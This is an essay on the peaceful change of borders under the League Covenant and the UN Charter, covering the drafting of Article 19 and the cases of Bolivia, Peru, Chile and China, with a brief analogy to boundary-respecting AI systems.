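# Peaceful change of borders, and whether bans on force serve the powers that already hold territory

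## The problem of banning force without another way to change borders

Peaceful change is the alteration of borders, treaties or rights between states without war. International lawyers and political scientists took up the term in the 1930s, though Josef Kunz (1939) still found it "new and rather ambiguous". For a long time, a state that could not buy a neighbour's territory or negotiate for it successfully could legally go to war for it. Between 1919 and 1945, governments gave up that option in three treaties and put almost nothing in its place. A state that wants another's land today may ask for it, but it has very little other recourse under international law if it is refused.

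Critics have objected to this arrangement since before the first of the three treaties took effect. They argue that a ban on force protects whoever happened to hold the territory when the ban began.

### Three treaties against force

The US State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* gives the text of the League's founding treaty, which took effect in January 1920. Under Article 10, members undertook to respect and preserve one another's territorial integrity and political independence against "external aggression". They therefore had to refrain from taking one another's land and help one another keep it if someone else attacked.

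War stayed lawful in some circumstances under the League Covenant. Articles 12 and 15 obliged a state with a serious dispute to take it to arbitration, to a court or to the League's Council, and to wait three months after the ruling or report before fighting. If the Council members outside the dispute could not agree unanimously on a report, League members kept the right to take whatever action they thought necessary. Lawyers of the period called these the "gaps" in the Covenant, though a state with a grievance might have seen them as its last remedy. Article 10 made it doubtful, however, that a state could lawfully annex territory even after a lawful war.

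The governments that signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris in 1928 renounced war as an instrument of national policy and agreed to settle every dispute only by peaceful means. In the preamble they also declared that changes in their relations should result from "a peaceful and orderly process". But two of the Pact's three articles rule out war, the third deals with ratification, and none mentions this process.

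Hungary, which had lost about two thirds of its former territory in the peace treaty of 1920, joined the Pact in October 1928 on the supposition that the signatories would look for peaceful ways to remedy injustices. Kunz (1933), in *The Law of Nations, Static and Dynamic*, quotes the note in which Hungary stated this. He also quotes a 1930 note from the discussions on bringing the Covenant into line with the Pact, in which Germany argued that governments could exclude war completely only if they also left no gap in the machinery for settling conflicts peacefully. Kunz calls the German reasoning sound.

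In 1945 the founders of the United Nations widened the ban again to cover threats and force short of war. Article 2(4) of the Charter forbids members "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. Article 2(3) requires them to settle disputes peacefully, and Article 33 lists the means, from negotiation to judicial settlement. The General Assembly may recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of a situation (Article 14), and the Security Council may recommend procedures or terms of settlement (Articles 36 to 38). Because these are only recommendations, a state that holds disputed territory can decline them and keep it, and another state that then tries to take it by force breaks the Charter.

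None of the three treaties gives a state a way to obtain a change that the other side refuses. Article 19 of the Covenant came closest, but it only let the League's Assembly advise members to reconsider treaties. Courts do not provide a way either. A court can decide where a border lawfully runs, but Hungary's complaint in 1928 was that the lawful border was unjust. The British lawyer John Fischer Williams remarked that one League-era scheme for compulsory arbitration meant maintaining the status quo.

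Inside a country, a legislature provides for peaceful change. Kunz called a legal order "static" if it has no rules for its own modification and "dynamic" if it has them, and he thought international law was static. A static order still changes, he wrote, but through violations of the law. He found a better sequence in the history of the German blood feud. An imperial law of 1235 allowed a man to feud only after he had taken his complaint to a judge and failed to get justice. The outright ban came in 1495, by which time, on Kunz's account, the authorities could guarantee a decision in every conflict and enforce it. In 1928, states prohibited war without first creating an authority that could do the same for their disputes.

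### Holders, claimants and two kinds of peaceful change

In these disputes, the holder is the party that possesses a territory or right, and the claimant is the party that wants that to change. Neither term implies that a party is in the right, because the holder may have stolen the land a generation ago or the claimant may be trying to steal it now. In November 1939, for example, Finland was a holder and the Soviet Union a claimant. The Soviet government demanded several strategic points and an area close to Leningrad. Finland proposed examining the claims under the two countries' non-aggression treaty, but the Soviet Union attacked on 30 November.

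A satisfied power is a state content with the existing distribution of territory and rights, while a dissatisfied power wants it revised. American jurists of the 1930s also spoke of "have" and "have-not" states, in a debate that Imlay (2024) reconstructs in *Hans Morgenthau, Peaceful Change, and the Origins of American Realism*. These labels are useful but imprecise, and Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont (2023) argue in *Whose Revisionism, Which International Order?* that what counts as revisionism depends on the rules in force and on the context. Japan, for example, came out of the First World War on the winning side, with a permanent voice in the League and a mandate (a territory to administer on the League's behalf) over Germany's Pacific islands north of the equator, but some of its politicians still thought the settlement was rigged against it.

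Writers also disagree about how much "peaceful" requires. Frederick Dunn (1959), in *Peaceful Change Today*, used the term to mean simply altering the international status quo by non-violent means. Others required more than the absence of violence. Kristensen (2019), in *‘Peaceful change’ in International Relations*, recovered from the interwar debates a distinction between negative and positive conceptions, which Peña, in *Transnational Social Movements and Peaceful Change*, summarises as a concern with avoiding war on one side and with consent, law and justice on the other. Negative peaceful change is any change made without war, including one that the holder concedes under threat. The Munich agreement of 1938 is an example, because Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany to avoid invasion. Positive peaceful change is also consensual, lawful or just. German reunification in 1990,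 which the two German states agreed on and their neighbours accepted, is one of the clearest cases. Munich did lasting harm to the idea of peaceful change. Kristensen (2021), in *Peaceful Change after the World Wars*, identifies the habit of equating peaceful change with appeasement as one reason scholars neglected it after 1945.

Many transfers are hard to classify. In June 1939 France and Turkey agreed that Alexandretta, a district of French-mandated Syria, should pass to Turkey, and it did so the next month without a war. Syria, which lost the district, was not a signatory. Even the parties' own consent may not be fully free. Anders Wivel (2018) points out in E-IR's *Realism and Peaceful Change* that states often agree to peaceful change under the threat of war. By outlawing the threat as well as war itself, Article 2(4) removed the means that had produced many changes of the negative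 kind, and left the claimant dependent on the holder's willingness to give up territory.

### The charge in four parts

The complaint that a ban on force serves those who already hold territory combines four claims about the ban: what it does, who benefits from it, whether its defenders are sincere, and what consequences follow. A person can accept one and reject the others, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

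One claim about the ban's effect is that it freezes the distribution of territory. The League's own lawyers denied this. In a 1921 report to the Assembly, the Dutch jurist Struycken held that Article 10 did not aim to perpetuate the borders of the recent peace treaties and that legitimate means could still alter them. Such means could work when the holder was willing. Iraq, for example, ceased to be a British mandate in October 1932, after Britain itself had put Iraq forward, the League's Council had set conditions, and the Assembly had voted unanimously to admit it. A harder test is whether borders can change when the holder refuses. Legal instruments show which routes exist on paper for that situation, the diplomatic record shows what happened when claimants tried them, and case studies show what else ever moved an unwilling holder. Statistics can add how often borders change and by what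 means. But a low count proves less than it seems to, because borders also stay where they are when nobody wants to move them, so researchers would need to count the claims as well.

Critics also claim that banning force benefits the strong most. Konoe Fumimaro, a 27-year-old nobleman who later became Japan's prime minister, made this argument late in 1918, just before he left for the Paris Peace Conference. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, he expected the League to be a tool for strengthening Western colonial rule, and thought that Japan, a latecomer like Germany, had an interest in destroying the status quo. A guarantee of existing borders did suit empires that had finished expanding. But it might help small states with large neighbours most, such as Finland in 1939, because they cannot defend their territory alone as strong states usually can. Small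 states also behaved as though they had something to protect. When Greece in 1929 and Romania in 1931 accepted outside settlement of their disputes, each made an exception for questions touching its own territory.

Bargaining models are the natural tool for working out whether a ban on force favors states that already hold territory. They compare what each side could expect with and without the option of force, which separates cases where the holder is strong from cases where the claimant is. Their answers are only as good as their assumptions about who would win a war and what each side would lose by fighting. Statistics on which states used to lose territory can show whether those assumptions are realistic.

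The claim about sincerity is that powers that hold territory present their own interest as universal morality. Its best-known advocate was the British historian E. H. Carr. According to The National Interest's *E.H. Carr*, he counted among the errors of the League's supporters the belief that what seemed right to satisfied powers would also seem right to the rest. Fischer Williams made a similar point in 1928 about a general treaty on the settlement of disputes, guessing that it would appeal mainly to states that never expected to ask for a change. Drafting records are the most useful evidence on sincerity because they show what negotiators considered and struck out. The diplomatic record also shows whether they applied their principles when a case went against them. A ban on force could still be a good rule even if the states behind it were proven to have had bad motives.

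States that claim territory also have interests they can present as principles. Konoe's essay, translated in the Japan Society's *We must do away with economic imperialism*, appeals to "justice and humanism", but Konoe also wanted room for Japan to expand. However, Shoji (2020) warns that readers have tended to emphasise the essay's radical side with Japan's later wars in mind.

The last claim, which has a long history, is that an order that cannot change ends in war or loses its claim to obedience. Carr (2016), in *Peaceful Change*, a chapter first published in 1939, starts from Edmund Burke's remark that a state without the means of change has no means of preserving itself. Fischer Williams thought a completely rigid framework was bound to collapse violently. Edwin Borchard, a Yale law professor and a bitter critic of the League, told a State Department official in 1935 that preserving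 the status quo might be more destructive than changing it, and that "volcanic outbursts" would occur under the existing system. He had trouble saying what should be done instead. Imlay observes that, on Borchard's own analysis, satisfied powers would not willingly make concessions and dissatisfied ones would not wait for ever.

Borchard's main opponent, Quincy Wright of the University of Chicago, agreed that the world needed some machinery for changing the status quo, but held that collective security, the joint defence of members against attack, had to come first. Kunz's feud story fits Borchard's view that the procedure for change should come before the ban on force. Putting the ban first requires claimants to trust that a procedure will follow, when satisfied powers have little reason to supply one. But if the procedure comes first, states have to put their territory up for discussion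 while their neighbours are still free to attack. Dunn, writing in 1937, doubted that the order was the issue. He argued that procedures would work only if states were more rational or less nationalistic, and that such states would not need them.

The historical evidence doesn't settle whether banning force without another way to change borders leads to war. The war of 1939 followed twenty years of guaranteed borders, but Germany, Italy and Japan had many other reasons for fighting, and the concession at Munich did not stop Germany. Since 1945 the ban has been stricter and the provision for peaceful change hardly better, yet Wivel notes a marked fall in wars between states over the decades after 1946. This is evidence against the view that a rigid order must end in war, though nuclear weapons and trade also changed what states stood to lose by fighting over the same period. It is even harder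 to measure whether such a ban makes states less willing to obey the rules, since a government that means to break a rule anyway has every reason to call it unjust.

The same question arises in AI safety, where some researchers propose systems that avoid violating the boundaries of people, groups or institutions. A boundary here is the interface between an agent's inside and its surroundings. If such a system had no procedure for reconsidering boundaries, it would defend every holding that existed when it started work, including those taken by force or fraud.

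## Drafting records: how revision was separated from the guarantee of territory in 1919 and 1945

US President Woodrow Wilson first put the guarantee of territory and the means of changing it into one article. He took the idea from a draft by his adviser Edward House. The Office of the Historian's *Proposals for a League of Nations* dates that draft to 16 July 1918. House had qualified the guarantee because he thought an absolute one would be too rigid. He suggested, for example, that Canada might one day want to join the United States.

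### Wilson's combined article

Article III of Wilson's corrected *Draft Covenant* commits members to guarantee one another's independence and territory, but it allows "territorial readjustments". These may be made in response to changes in the population's make-up and aspirations, under the principle of self-determination, or when three-fourths of the League's delegates judge that the welfare of the peoples concerned demands them. Any readjustment must be "agreeable to those peoples", and fairness may require compensation.

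The government holding the land had no veto under this article, although the people living there did. This offered claimants far more than any later text. But Wilson left out most of the procedure, including who would consult the inhabitants and what would happen if the holder refused to leave. His later additions made the article harder to interpret. A new Executive Council had to agree to the delegates' actions first, and three negative votes there would block them. Most of the delegates' resolutions would also count only as recommendations, unless they came under a power that the Covenant gave the delegates directly. It is unclear whether Wilson counted moving a border among those powers.

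Robert Lansing, Wilson's secretary of state, printed the article in his memoir and complained that nobody could tell from it when a member was entitled to call on the guarantors. He thought a guarantee with such conditions would cause discord. He made these criticisms in hindsight, but in December 1918, before he had seen Wilson's text, he had sent the president a substitute with its own escape clause. Each state would promise not to violate another's territory unless an arbitral tribunal or three-fourths of an international council authorised it. The clause did not mention the inhabitants' wishes.

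Lansing preferred a promise of restraint because he thought a promise of defence would rest on force and put the great powers in charge. He also doubted that a treaty could commit the United States to fight, since only Congress could declare war. According to Lansing, Wilson never replied.

### Two articles in place of one

David Hunter Miller, the American delegation's legal adviser, attacked Wilson's readjustment clause in January 1919. The peace conference was about to draw borders that many people would resent. Miller argued that a standing promise of readjustment would make their resentment permanent, push governments into propaganda and legalise campaigns to recover lost land across eastern Europe. He could hold this view even if he thought the new borders unjust, as long as he thought leaving them open would be worse.

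Lord Robert Cecil, who led Britain's work on the League, proposed a different solution in the British draft of 20 January. It also guaranteed territory, but it let the League recommend changing a border that no longer suited the situation. If the parties rejected the recommendation, other members would no longer have to protect that territory against attack. A holder could still refuse, but refusal would bring back the threat of war. That threat would have forced a weak holder to give way, but a strong one could have ignored the League and kept the land.

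Neither version survived. At the start of February, American and British lawyers merged the two governments' drafts into a text with a guarantee and no provision for moving borders. Wilson disliked this text and had his own draft reworked overnight, but that version also left out the readjustments. He gave no clear explanation. Miller's criticism may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted to keep British support.

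M. Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* followed each article through the minutes of the commission that wrote the Covenant. Cecil wanted the guarantee to require members only to respect one another's territory, not to "preserve" it, but the commission refused. Florence Wilson also noted that the word "external" in the final Article 10 meant the League could act against forcible annexation from outside but could not suppress a national movement inside a member's borders. The guarantee therefore did not protect a government against secession.

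The British brought revision back as a separate clause, proposing that the League's assembly provide for the periodic revision of obsolete treaties. President Wilson offered weaker wording, under which the assembly could advise members to reconsider such treaties, and the commission accepted it. Florence Wilson records the clause as Article 23, then 25, then 24, before it became Article 19, nine articles after the territorial guarantee it might have qualified.

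Some people on the winning side thought the guarantee now went too far. Robert Borden, the prime minister of Canada, wanted Article 10 deleted or amended. He thought a government that signed it was declaring that every existing border was just and would remain so. Elihu Root, a former American secretary of state, proposed letting members drop the article after five years, because he thought no generation could fix the distribution of power and territory for the next. The conference made neither change, but it let members leave the League on two years' notice. President Wilson had first proposed that they stay for at least ten years.

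### What Article 19 allowed

The Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations* gives the final wording, almost every phrase of which limited what a claimant could expect. The Assembly "may from time to time advise" members to reconsider treaties "which have become inapplicable" and to consider "international conditions whose continuance might endanger the peace of the world".

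Article 19 of the League Covenant provided that the Assembly "may" advise members to reconsider treaties, which gave it a power but no duty. Article 11 let any member draw attention to a threat to peace, so a claimant could bring a complaint to the League, but it had no right to a decision. Under Article 10, by contrast, members "undertake" to preserve one another's territory.

Article 19 only allowed the Assembly to "advise", so a state holding territory could decline and keep both the land and the League's guarantee of it. Under Cecil's January draft, the state would have lost the guarantee. A recommendation under Article 15 had more weight. If the Council agreed on a report unanimously, not counting the parties to the dispute, members promised not to go to war with any party that complied.

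The phrase "reconsideration by Members of the League" left revision to the states concerned, and the Assembly could not rewrite a treaty itself. A state that held territory under a treaty could reread it, decide to keep it unchanged, and claim to have done all that the Assembly asked. The phrase also offered little to states outside the League, which included the two that complained most loudly, Hungary until 1922 and Germany until 1926.

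"Inapplicable" is the hardest word to interpret. An alliance against a state that has since disappeared is plainly inapplicable. But a treaty that cedes a province takes full effect when the province changes hands, so it is hard to see how it could later become inapplicable. One broader reading connects the word to *rebus sic stantibus*, the doctrine that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. Even this reading would not have helped Hungary much, because Hungary complained that its border had been unfair from the first day and so could not easily point to a change.

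The phrase about "international conditions" was wider and could cover a border, but the test was danger to the peace of the world. A well-armed state that was losing patience could meet that test more easily than a weak state with a better case.

### Whose votes counted

Under Article 5, decisions of the Assembly and the Council needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, except on procedural matters or where the Covenant provided otherwise. Cecil had suggested this rule. Article 19 made no exception to it, so on a plain reading, a state that held territory under a treaty could sit in the Assembly and veto advice about that treaty.

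The drafters expressly excluded an interested party's vote in Article 15 and in the clause on expelling members, which suggests they meant it to count under Article 19, though lawyers could dispute this. A remark of Cecil's supports the same reading. When General Smuts of South Africa asked whether states summoned to the Council could vote there, Cecil answered, in Florence Wilson's summary, that the League should not be able to dispose of a state's rights without that state's consent.

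On the other side, the Permanent Court of International Justice gave an opinion in 1925 on a dispute over the frontier between Turkey and Iraq, for which Britain was responsible as mandatory power. It advised that the League Council had to be unanimous in fixing the frontier, but should not count the votes of Turkey and Britain, because nobody should be judge in his own cause. The Council's decision was binding, and one could argue that mere advice under Article 19 called for even less protection of the state holding the territory. One could also treat Article 19 advice as a wish, which the Assembly often passed by majority. The League never settled the voting rule for Article 19.

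After Japan invaded Manchuria, the legal force of the League's resolutions depended on whether Japan's own vote counted. In October 1931 the Council, acting under Article 11, called on Japan to withdraw its troops, but Japan's lone vote against the resolution deprived it of legal force. In February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan under Article 15. Japan again cast the only vote against, but the Office of the Historian explains that its vote did not count.

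Even if the holder's vote had not counted, other states could still have blocked most claimants. If Hungary had asked for advice about Transylvania, the Assembly might have ignored Romania's vote, but Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, which had also gained land from Hungary, could have voted no.

The commission of 1919 had considered moving away from unanimity in disputes. Belgium wanted to give the Council more power, and France, Serbia and Greece supported it. According to Florence Wilson, the Greek delegate suggested that a large majority, such as four of the five great powers and three of the four smaller members, might bind the parties. Britain and the United States opposed making majority decisions binding. A subcommittee then drafted a milder sentence, under which the Council would consider how to carry out a recommendation that a party had refused, but the commission dropped this too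 at President Wilson's suggestion.

### San Francisco and "regardless of origin"

The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China published a plan for the League's successor in October 1944, after talks at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. They did not carry over Article 19. The new General Assembly could recommend ways to adjust situations likely to harm the general welfare, but that provision did not mention treaties.

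Herbert Wright (1945), in *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant*, compared the two a few weeks before the founding conference opened in San Francisco. The proposals dropped the League's unanimity rule and let two-thirds of the Assembly members present and voting pass a recommendation. But the Assembly could not make one on its own initiative about a security matter that the Security Council was dealing with. Wright saw that the Council could therefore block such a recommendation by taking up the same question.

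At San Francisco, Bolivia asked for an explicit provision on treaty revision. It had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, ceded it in a 1904 treaty, and tried to have that treaty revised under Article 19 in 1920. Chile opposed the request because such a provision would have invited a challenge to its title.

Soviet opposition mattered more, because the conference could not produce a workable Charter without the Soviet Union. Its border had moved far west since 1939, and it was making new treaties in eastern Europe. Soviet diplomats argued that a revision clause would help the defeated enemy states undo the peace. That fear was reasonable after the 1930s, but it was also convenient for a government with so much new territory to protect.

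Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan and a member of the American delegation, strongly supported revision. Before the conference he had proposed that the new organisation should be able to recommend changes to treaties and earlier international decisions that caused injustice. He had Poland in mind. The great powers had dealt with its eastern frontier and government at Yalta in February, and Michigan had many Polish-American voters.

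In early May the four sponsoring governments agreed on a compromise that neither named treaties nor exempted them. The Assembly could recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, "regardless of origin", that it thought likely to impair the general welfare or friendly relations among nations. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, immediately told reporters that the sponsors had rejected treaty revision. Vandenberg answered that the Assembly could still deal with a situation that a treaty had caused. Bolivia did not get its explicit clause, and the compromise became Article 14 of the Charter.

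Article 14 is in several ways more favorable to a claimant than Article 19 was. The claimant does not have to show that a treaty is inapplicable or that world peace is in danger. The state holding the territory can vote against a recommendation but cannot block one alone. The article also covers situations that arise from violations of the Charter's purposes, which include respect for self-determination. But the restriction that Wright noticed survived as Article 12, and the Assembly can still only make recommendations.

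The delegates at San Francisco did agree on a timetable for revising one treaty, the Charter itself. Many smaller states disliked the veto of the five permanent members of the Security Council and wanted a chance to reopen the subject. Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council (nine since the Council grew) can call a conference to review the Charter. If no conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda automatically, and a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could approve it.

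The discontented states thus got a date for discussing the veto, but all five states that held it would have to ratify any amendment. Article 109 did not help a state that wanted a border changed. The Assembly decided in 1955 that a review conference should take place "at an appropriate time", but did not set a date.

### What the records show about motives

The drafting records contain a good deal of evidence for the claim that powers with territory presented their interests as principles. Wilson's *Draft Covenant* would have barred every state from annexing the lands of the defeated empires. Australia, New Zealand and South Africa wanted the German colonies they had conquered. Under the final Article 22, they received those colonies as mandates, which they could administer under their own laws "as integral portions" of their territory.

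The commission was also inconsistent about its procedure. Japan proposed that the Covenant endorse the equality of nations. Eleven of the seventeen members present supported the proposal, but President Wilson, in the chair, ruled that it had failed because the vote was not unanimous. Yet the commission had chosen Geneva as the League's seat by a majority, and Florence Wilson records that the president defended that decision at the same meeting.

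The states with the most reason to want borders revised were mostly absent from the drafting. In May 1919 Germany sent the Allies a scheme for a League in 66 articles. According to the Office of the Historian, the Allies replied that their own proposals were much more practical and declined to discuss the German scheme until the League existed. Wright listed Germany, Japan, Hungary and Bulgaria among the states not invited to San Francisco in 1945.

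Yet governments did not always take the side that their holdings would suggest. Britain had the largest empire in the world, but it tried to loosen the guarantee and proposed the article on revision. Its motive may have been self-interest, since Britain had little to gain from a promise to fight for Romania's borders, and Canada had even less. Self-interest explains a lot of what delegations did in 1919, but for several of them it meant avoiding other countries' wars.

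Drafting papers can also mislead about what their writers believed. When Lansing sent Wilson his substitute in December 1918, he declared himself "earnestly in favor" of the guarantee and called it the heart of the League. In his memoir he admits that he thought any guarantee questionable and had written as he did out of expediency. The memoir is not neutral either, since Wilson had forced him out of office in 1920. Minutes are probably even less candid, because delegates were speaking in front of the people they were bargaining with.

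Miller wanted to prevent endless agitation over borders, but a government that simply wanted to keep its land would have asked for the same deletion. We cannot tell from his memorandum which motive moved the people who agreed with him.

The rejected drafts are firmer evidence. In January 1919 the negotiators had one draft that let three-fourths of the delegates support a territorial change over the objection of the state holding the territory, and another that withdrew protection from a state that refused such a change. They adopted neither, so the weakness of Article 19 cannot have been an oversight.

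## The diplomatic record: what happened when states invoked Article 19

The League's Assembly never advised a member to reconsider a treaty. Ku (1994), in *Abolition of China's Unequal Treaties and the Search for Regional Stability*, counts only two disputes that led states to invoke Article 19. Bolivia and Peru asked in 1920 for revision of their treaties with Chile, and China appealed in 1925 and 1929 over privileges that foreign powers had been extracting from it since 1842.

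### Bolivia and Peru against Chile

Chile also occupied southern Peru during the war in which Bolivia lost its coast. Under the peace Peru made in October 1883, Chile was to hold the Peruvian provinces of Tacna and Arica for ten years, after which the inhabitants would vote on which country should keep them, but the vote never took place. Bolivia at first signed only a truce. It ceded its nitrate-rich coast by treaty on 20 October 1904, in return for money, free transit and a railway from Arica to La Paz. Harold Temperley (1922), in *The Second Year of the League*, judged that Bolivia had done so under duress.

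Peru had the better legal case because it could complain that Chile had failed to carry out a treaty, whereas Bolivia wanted to escape one that Chile had largely carried out. Peru also moved first. In January 1920, the month the League came into being, its national assembly resolved to take the claim to the League's Council, according to a wire report in Utah Digital Newspapers.

Bolivia and Peru were awkward partners because both wanted Arica. *Las conferencias de Washington y la proposición Kellogg* (González Miranda and Ovando Santana, 2019) studies how Bolivia pressed its own claim to the port as a third party to the dispute between Chile and Peru. Peru denied that claim, and anti-Peruvian disorders broke out in Bolivia in March 1920, according to the U.S. State Department's *Assertion of Bolivia's claim to a port on the Pacific*. Both governments nevertheless turned to the League that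 autumn. In November, Chile's delegation was already contesting Peru's request in a letter catalogued as *Revision of the treaty of 20th October 1883 between Chile and Pérou* (Chilean Delegation to the League of Nations, 1920).

Peru then dropped out. David Jayne Hill's *The Second Assembly of the League of Nations* (1922) lists it among the six members that sent nobody to the 1921 Assembly, although a press cable in Papers Past's *Meeting at Geneva* reported that Peru had promised to support Bolivia there.

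Bolivia's request came up on 7 September 1921. Agustín Edwards of Chile called it inadmissible. The Chilean delegates argued that Article 19 could not apply to the 1904 treaty because the parties had already carried it out, and hinted that the League should stay out of a purely American affair. The hint mattered because the Covenant expressly preserved the Monroe Doctrine, the United States' policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas, and the United States had not joined the League. Temperley thought the danger of offending the United States was a much more serious obstacle than Chile's opposition.

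The Assembly's president adjourned the discussion, and its officers asked three jurists among the delegates what powers Article 19 gave the Assembly. Edwards was one of the officers because he chaired the finance committee. Bolivia's delegate agreed to wait for the answer, according to the New Zealand Government's report on the session.

The jurists delivered their opinion on 22 September, and the League published it five days later. They found Bolivia's request out of order because it asked for revision, and the Assembly "cannot of itself modify any treaty", since only the states that made a treaty can change it. The Assembly could give advice when a treaty had become inapplicable or when there was a danger to peace. The jurists considered a treaty inapplicable if conditions had changed so radically since its signing, "either materially or morally", that nobody could reasonably go on applying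 it. They described the danger to peace only in the article's own words.

Temperley complained that the jurists had quashed the request on a technicality. He was right about its form, and Bolivia could have returned a year later with a request for advice in the approved words. The definition of "inapplicable" would have been harder to satisfy, because Bolivia, like Hungary, objected to the original terms and could not easily point to a later change. Since the definition included the word "morally", Bolivia might have argued that after 1919 decent opinion no longer accepted such terms. But the same argument would have applied to almost every treaty that ended a war, including those signed in Paris two years earlier, and it is hard to imagine the Assembly accepting it.

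The wording puzzled lawyers too. One able lawyer admitted to New Zealand's delegate that he did not know exactly what the English text meant. Temperley suspected a mistranslation and thought "inapplicable" should have been "obsolete". However, the French text, as quoted in Kunz's *The Problem of Revision in International Law* (1939), also has *inapplicables*.

On 28 September Bolivia's delegate, Aramayo, compared his country to the lamb in the fable and Chile to the wolf. Edwards said he was satisfied with the jurists' opinion and offered direct talks. Aramayo apparently accepted, withdrew the request and reserved Bolivia's right to appeal again. Temperley believed that Bolivia had gained something, because Chile had had to defend itself in public and most people recognised the moral force of Bolivia's case.

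The talks did not give Bolivia a port, and it still has no coast. The papers in its case at the International Court of Justice (2014) include a letter from Chile to the League's Assembly in September 1922 and notes which the two governments were still exchanging in February 1923.

Peru did better outside the League. It could bargain with the unkept promise of a plebiscite, while Bolivia had only a sense of injustice. The U.S. State Department's *The Tacna-Arica question* records that in 1921 Chile proposed holding the plebiscite and Peru proposed arbitration instead. The United States took up the dispute, and in 1926 its secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, suggested that Chile and Peru hand Tacna and Arica to Bolivia for compensation. Peru refused. In June 1929 Chile and Peru signed the Treaty of Lima, which appears with its protocol among the papers at the International Court of Justice.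 Peru recovered Tacna and Chile kept Arica. The protocol also barred either state from ceding any of this land to a third state without the other's agreement, so Bolivia would now need the consent of both governments to obtain Arica.

### China and the unequal treaties

China's complaint was mainly about rights, although it had also lost land. After Britain defeated it in two wars between 1839 and 1860, China signed treaties that opened ports to foreign trade and put its customs service under foreign management. Foreigners in China answered to their own consuls instead of Chinese courts, an arrangement called extraterritoriality. Most of the treaties also had a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave each power whatever China granted to another. Ku points out that this clause bound the powers together, so China could hardly renegotiate with one of them alone. From the 1920s Chinese nationalists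 called these agreements the unequal treaties.

Woodrow Wilson had encouraged China to look to the League. At the Paris conference the Allies let Japan keep Germany's former rights in Shandong province, partly because Britain and France had secretly agreed to support Japan. Wilson thought it better to honor a bad treaty than to tear it up. He assured the Chinese delegates that once the League existed, other powers would have a right to intervene on their behalf.

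China joined the League but found little support there over Shandong. It recovered the territory at the Washington Conference of 1921–22, which the United States had called to deal with naval armaments and the Pacific. Chinese and Japanese negotiators met thirty-six times with British and American observers present, and the United States pressed both sides to agree. The powers also promised to discuss tariffs and extraterritoriality later.

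When those discussions were slow to come, China tried Article 19. On 14 September 1925 its delegation offered the Assembly a draft resolution that mentioned the applicability of the article to the situation in China. Eight days later a redrafted text went to the Assembly without mentioning the article. It recorded the members' interest in China's suggestion that its international conditions might be considered "according to the spirit of the Covenant", their pleasure that the interested states would soon hold a conference in China, and their hope for a satisfactory solution.

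That conference opened in Beijing in October. The delegates accepted in principle that China should set its own tariffs from 1929, but civil war disrupted the talks, which broke up in 1926. The Assembly's resolution had not committed the treaty powers to anything, and they would probably have met in Beijing without it.

In 1929 China's delegate, C. C. Wu, remarked that the League had gone ten years without acting on Article 19, and moved that a committee study how to make it effective. The New Zealand Government's *The League of Nations* (1930) records that, in the Assembly's legal committee, the British delegate said the article belonged to the League's long-term development, and the Belgian delegate saw no need for a study because the Assembly had already discussed the question in 1921.

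Germany and Hungary supported China, calling Article 19 a necessary complement to the guarantee in Article 10. Their support may have done China more harm than good, as Ku observes, because everyone knew which treaties Germany wanted to revise. Wu acknowledged the fear that if China's treaties were reconsidered, treaties that kept other parts of the world in balance might be weakened too. He thought the fear was exaggerated, but Germany and Hungary had just given the other delegates a reason for it.

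The sub-committee met many times before it found a text that everyone could accept. The resolution confirmed that any member could bring a treaty before the Assembly "on its own responsibility", provided its application conformed to Article 19, but China did not get its committee. The sub-committee's chairman explained the phrase "on its own responsibility" as a warning that a state which did this would take on a grave responsibility. Delegates also stressed that a claimant could win at most the Assembly's moral support.

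Some holders were uneasy even about this. Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, which had formed the Little Entente to resist Hungarian claims, said they agreed only because the text did not go beyond Article 19. Several South American states said the same. Chile insisted that only a complete change of circumstances could justify an application.

Peru's delegate made the boldest suggestion, arguing that a state which refused the League's advice would create a threat of war, and that the Covenant's procedures for arbitration and Council reports would then apply. This would have given the advice some of the force it had in Cecil's draft of January 1919. The Belgian delegate replied that no state could be compelled to submit treaty revision to arbitration, and the idea went no further.

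China's unequal treaties ended by means other than Article 19. The Nationalist party unified most of China in 1928, and the United States recognised China's right to set its own tariffs that year. Extraterritoriality lasted until the Second World War made China an ally. In 1942 American and British officials wanted to encourage the Chinese government at a difficult moment, and in January 1943 both countries signed treaties giving up their special rights. Japan by then occupied the big ports where most of these rights had applied, so the two countries lost little by giving them up. The other treaty powers gave up theirs by 1947.

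Ku mostly credits the Nationalists' unification of the country, and thinks Japan's expansion mainly affected how and when the last privileges ended. The tariff agreements fit this view well, but extraterritoriality fits it less well, because the powers kept it for more than a decade after 1928 and gave it up within about a year of going to war with Japan. Britain also kept Hong Kong, which China had ceded in 1842, until 1997.

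### Why Germany and Hungary never applied

No dissatisfied state in Europe ever made a formal request under Article 19. Austria and Bulgaria could have made one from 1920, when they joined the League, Hungary from 1922 and Germany from 1926. After the resolution of 1929, they could not cite doubts about their right to be heard as a reason for not making one.

Governments were still interested in the principle. Kunz cites a speaker at the 1935 Assembly who called elasticity a part of security. In July 1937 the US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, endorsed the modification of treaties by orderly process. The governments of Bulgaria, Canada, Hungary, the Netherlands and Portugal, among others, wrote back to emphasise the need for peaceful change.

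Until 1933 Germany did better by bargaining directly. In August 1929, a few weeks before its delegates spoke in support of China, the occupying powers agreed at The Hague to take their last troops out of the Rhineland five years early. Germany's creditors reduced its reparations twice and then, in 1932, practically abandoned them. Quincy Wright (1936) noted in *Article 19 of the League Covenant and the Doctrine "Rebus Sic Stantibus"* that some parts of the Versailles treaty also had their own procedures for revision or termination. The Saar returned to Germany in 1935 after a plebiscite held under one such procedure.

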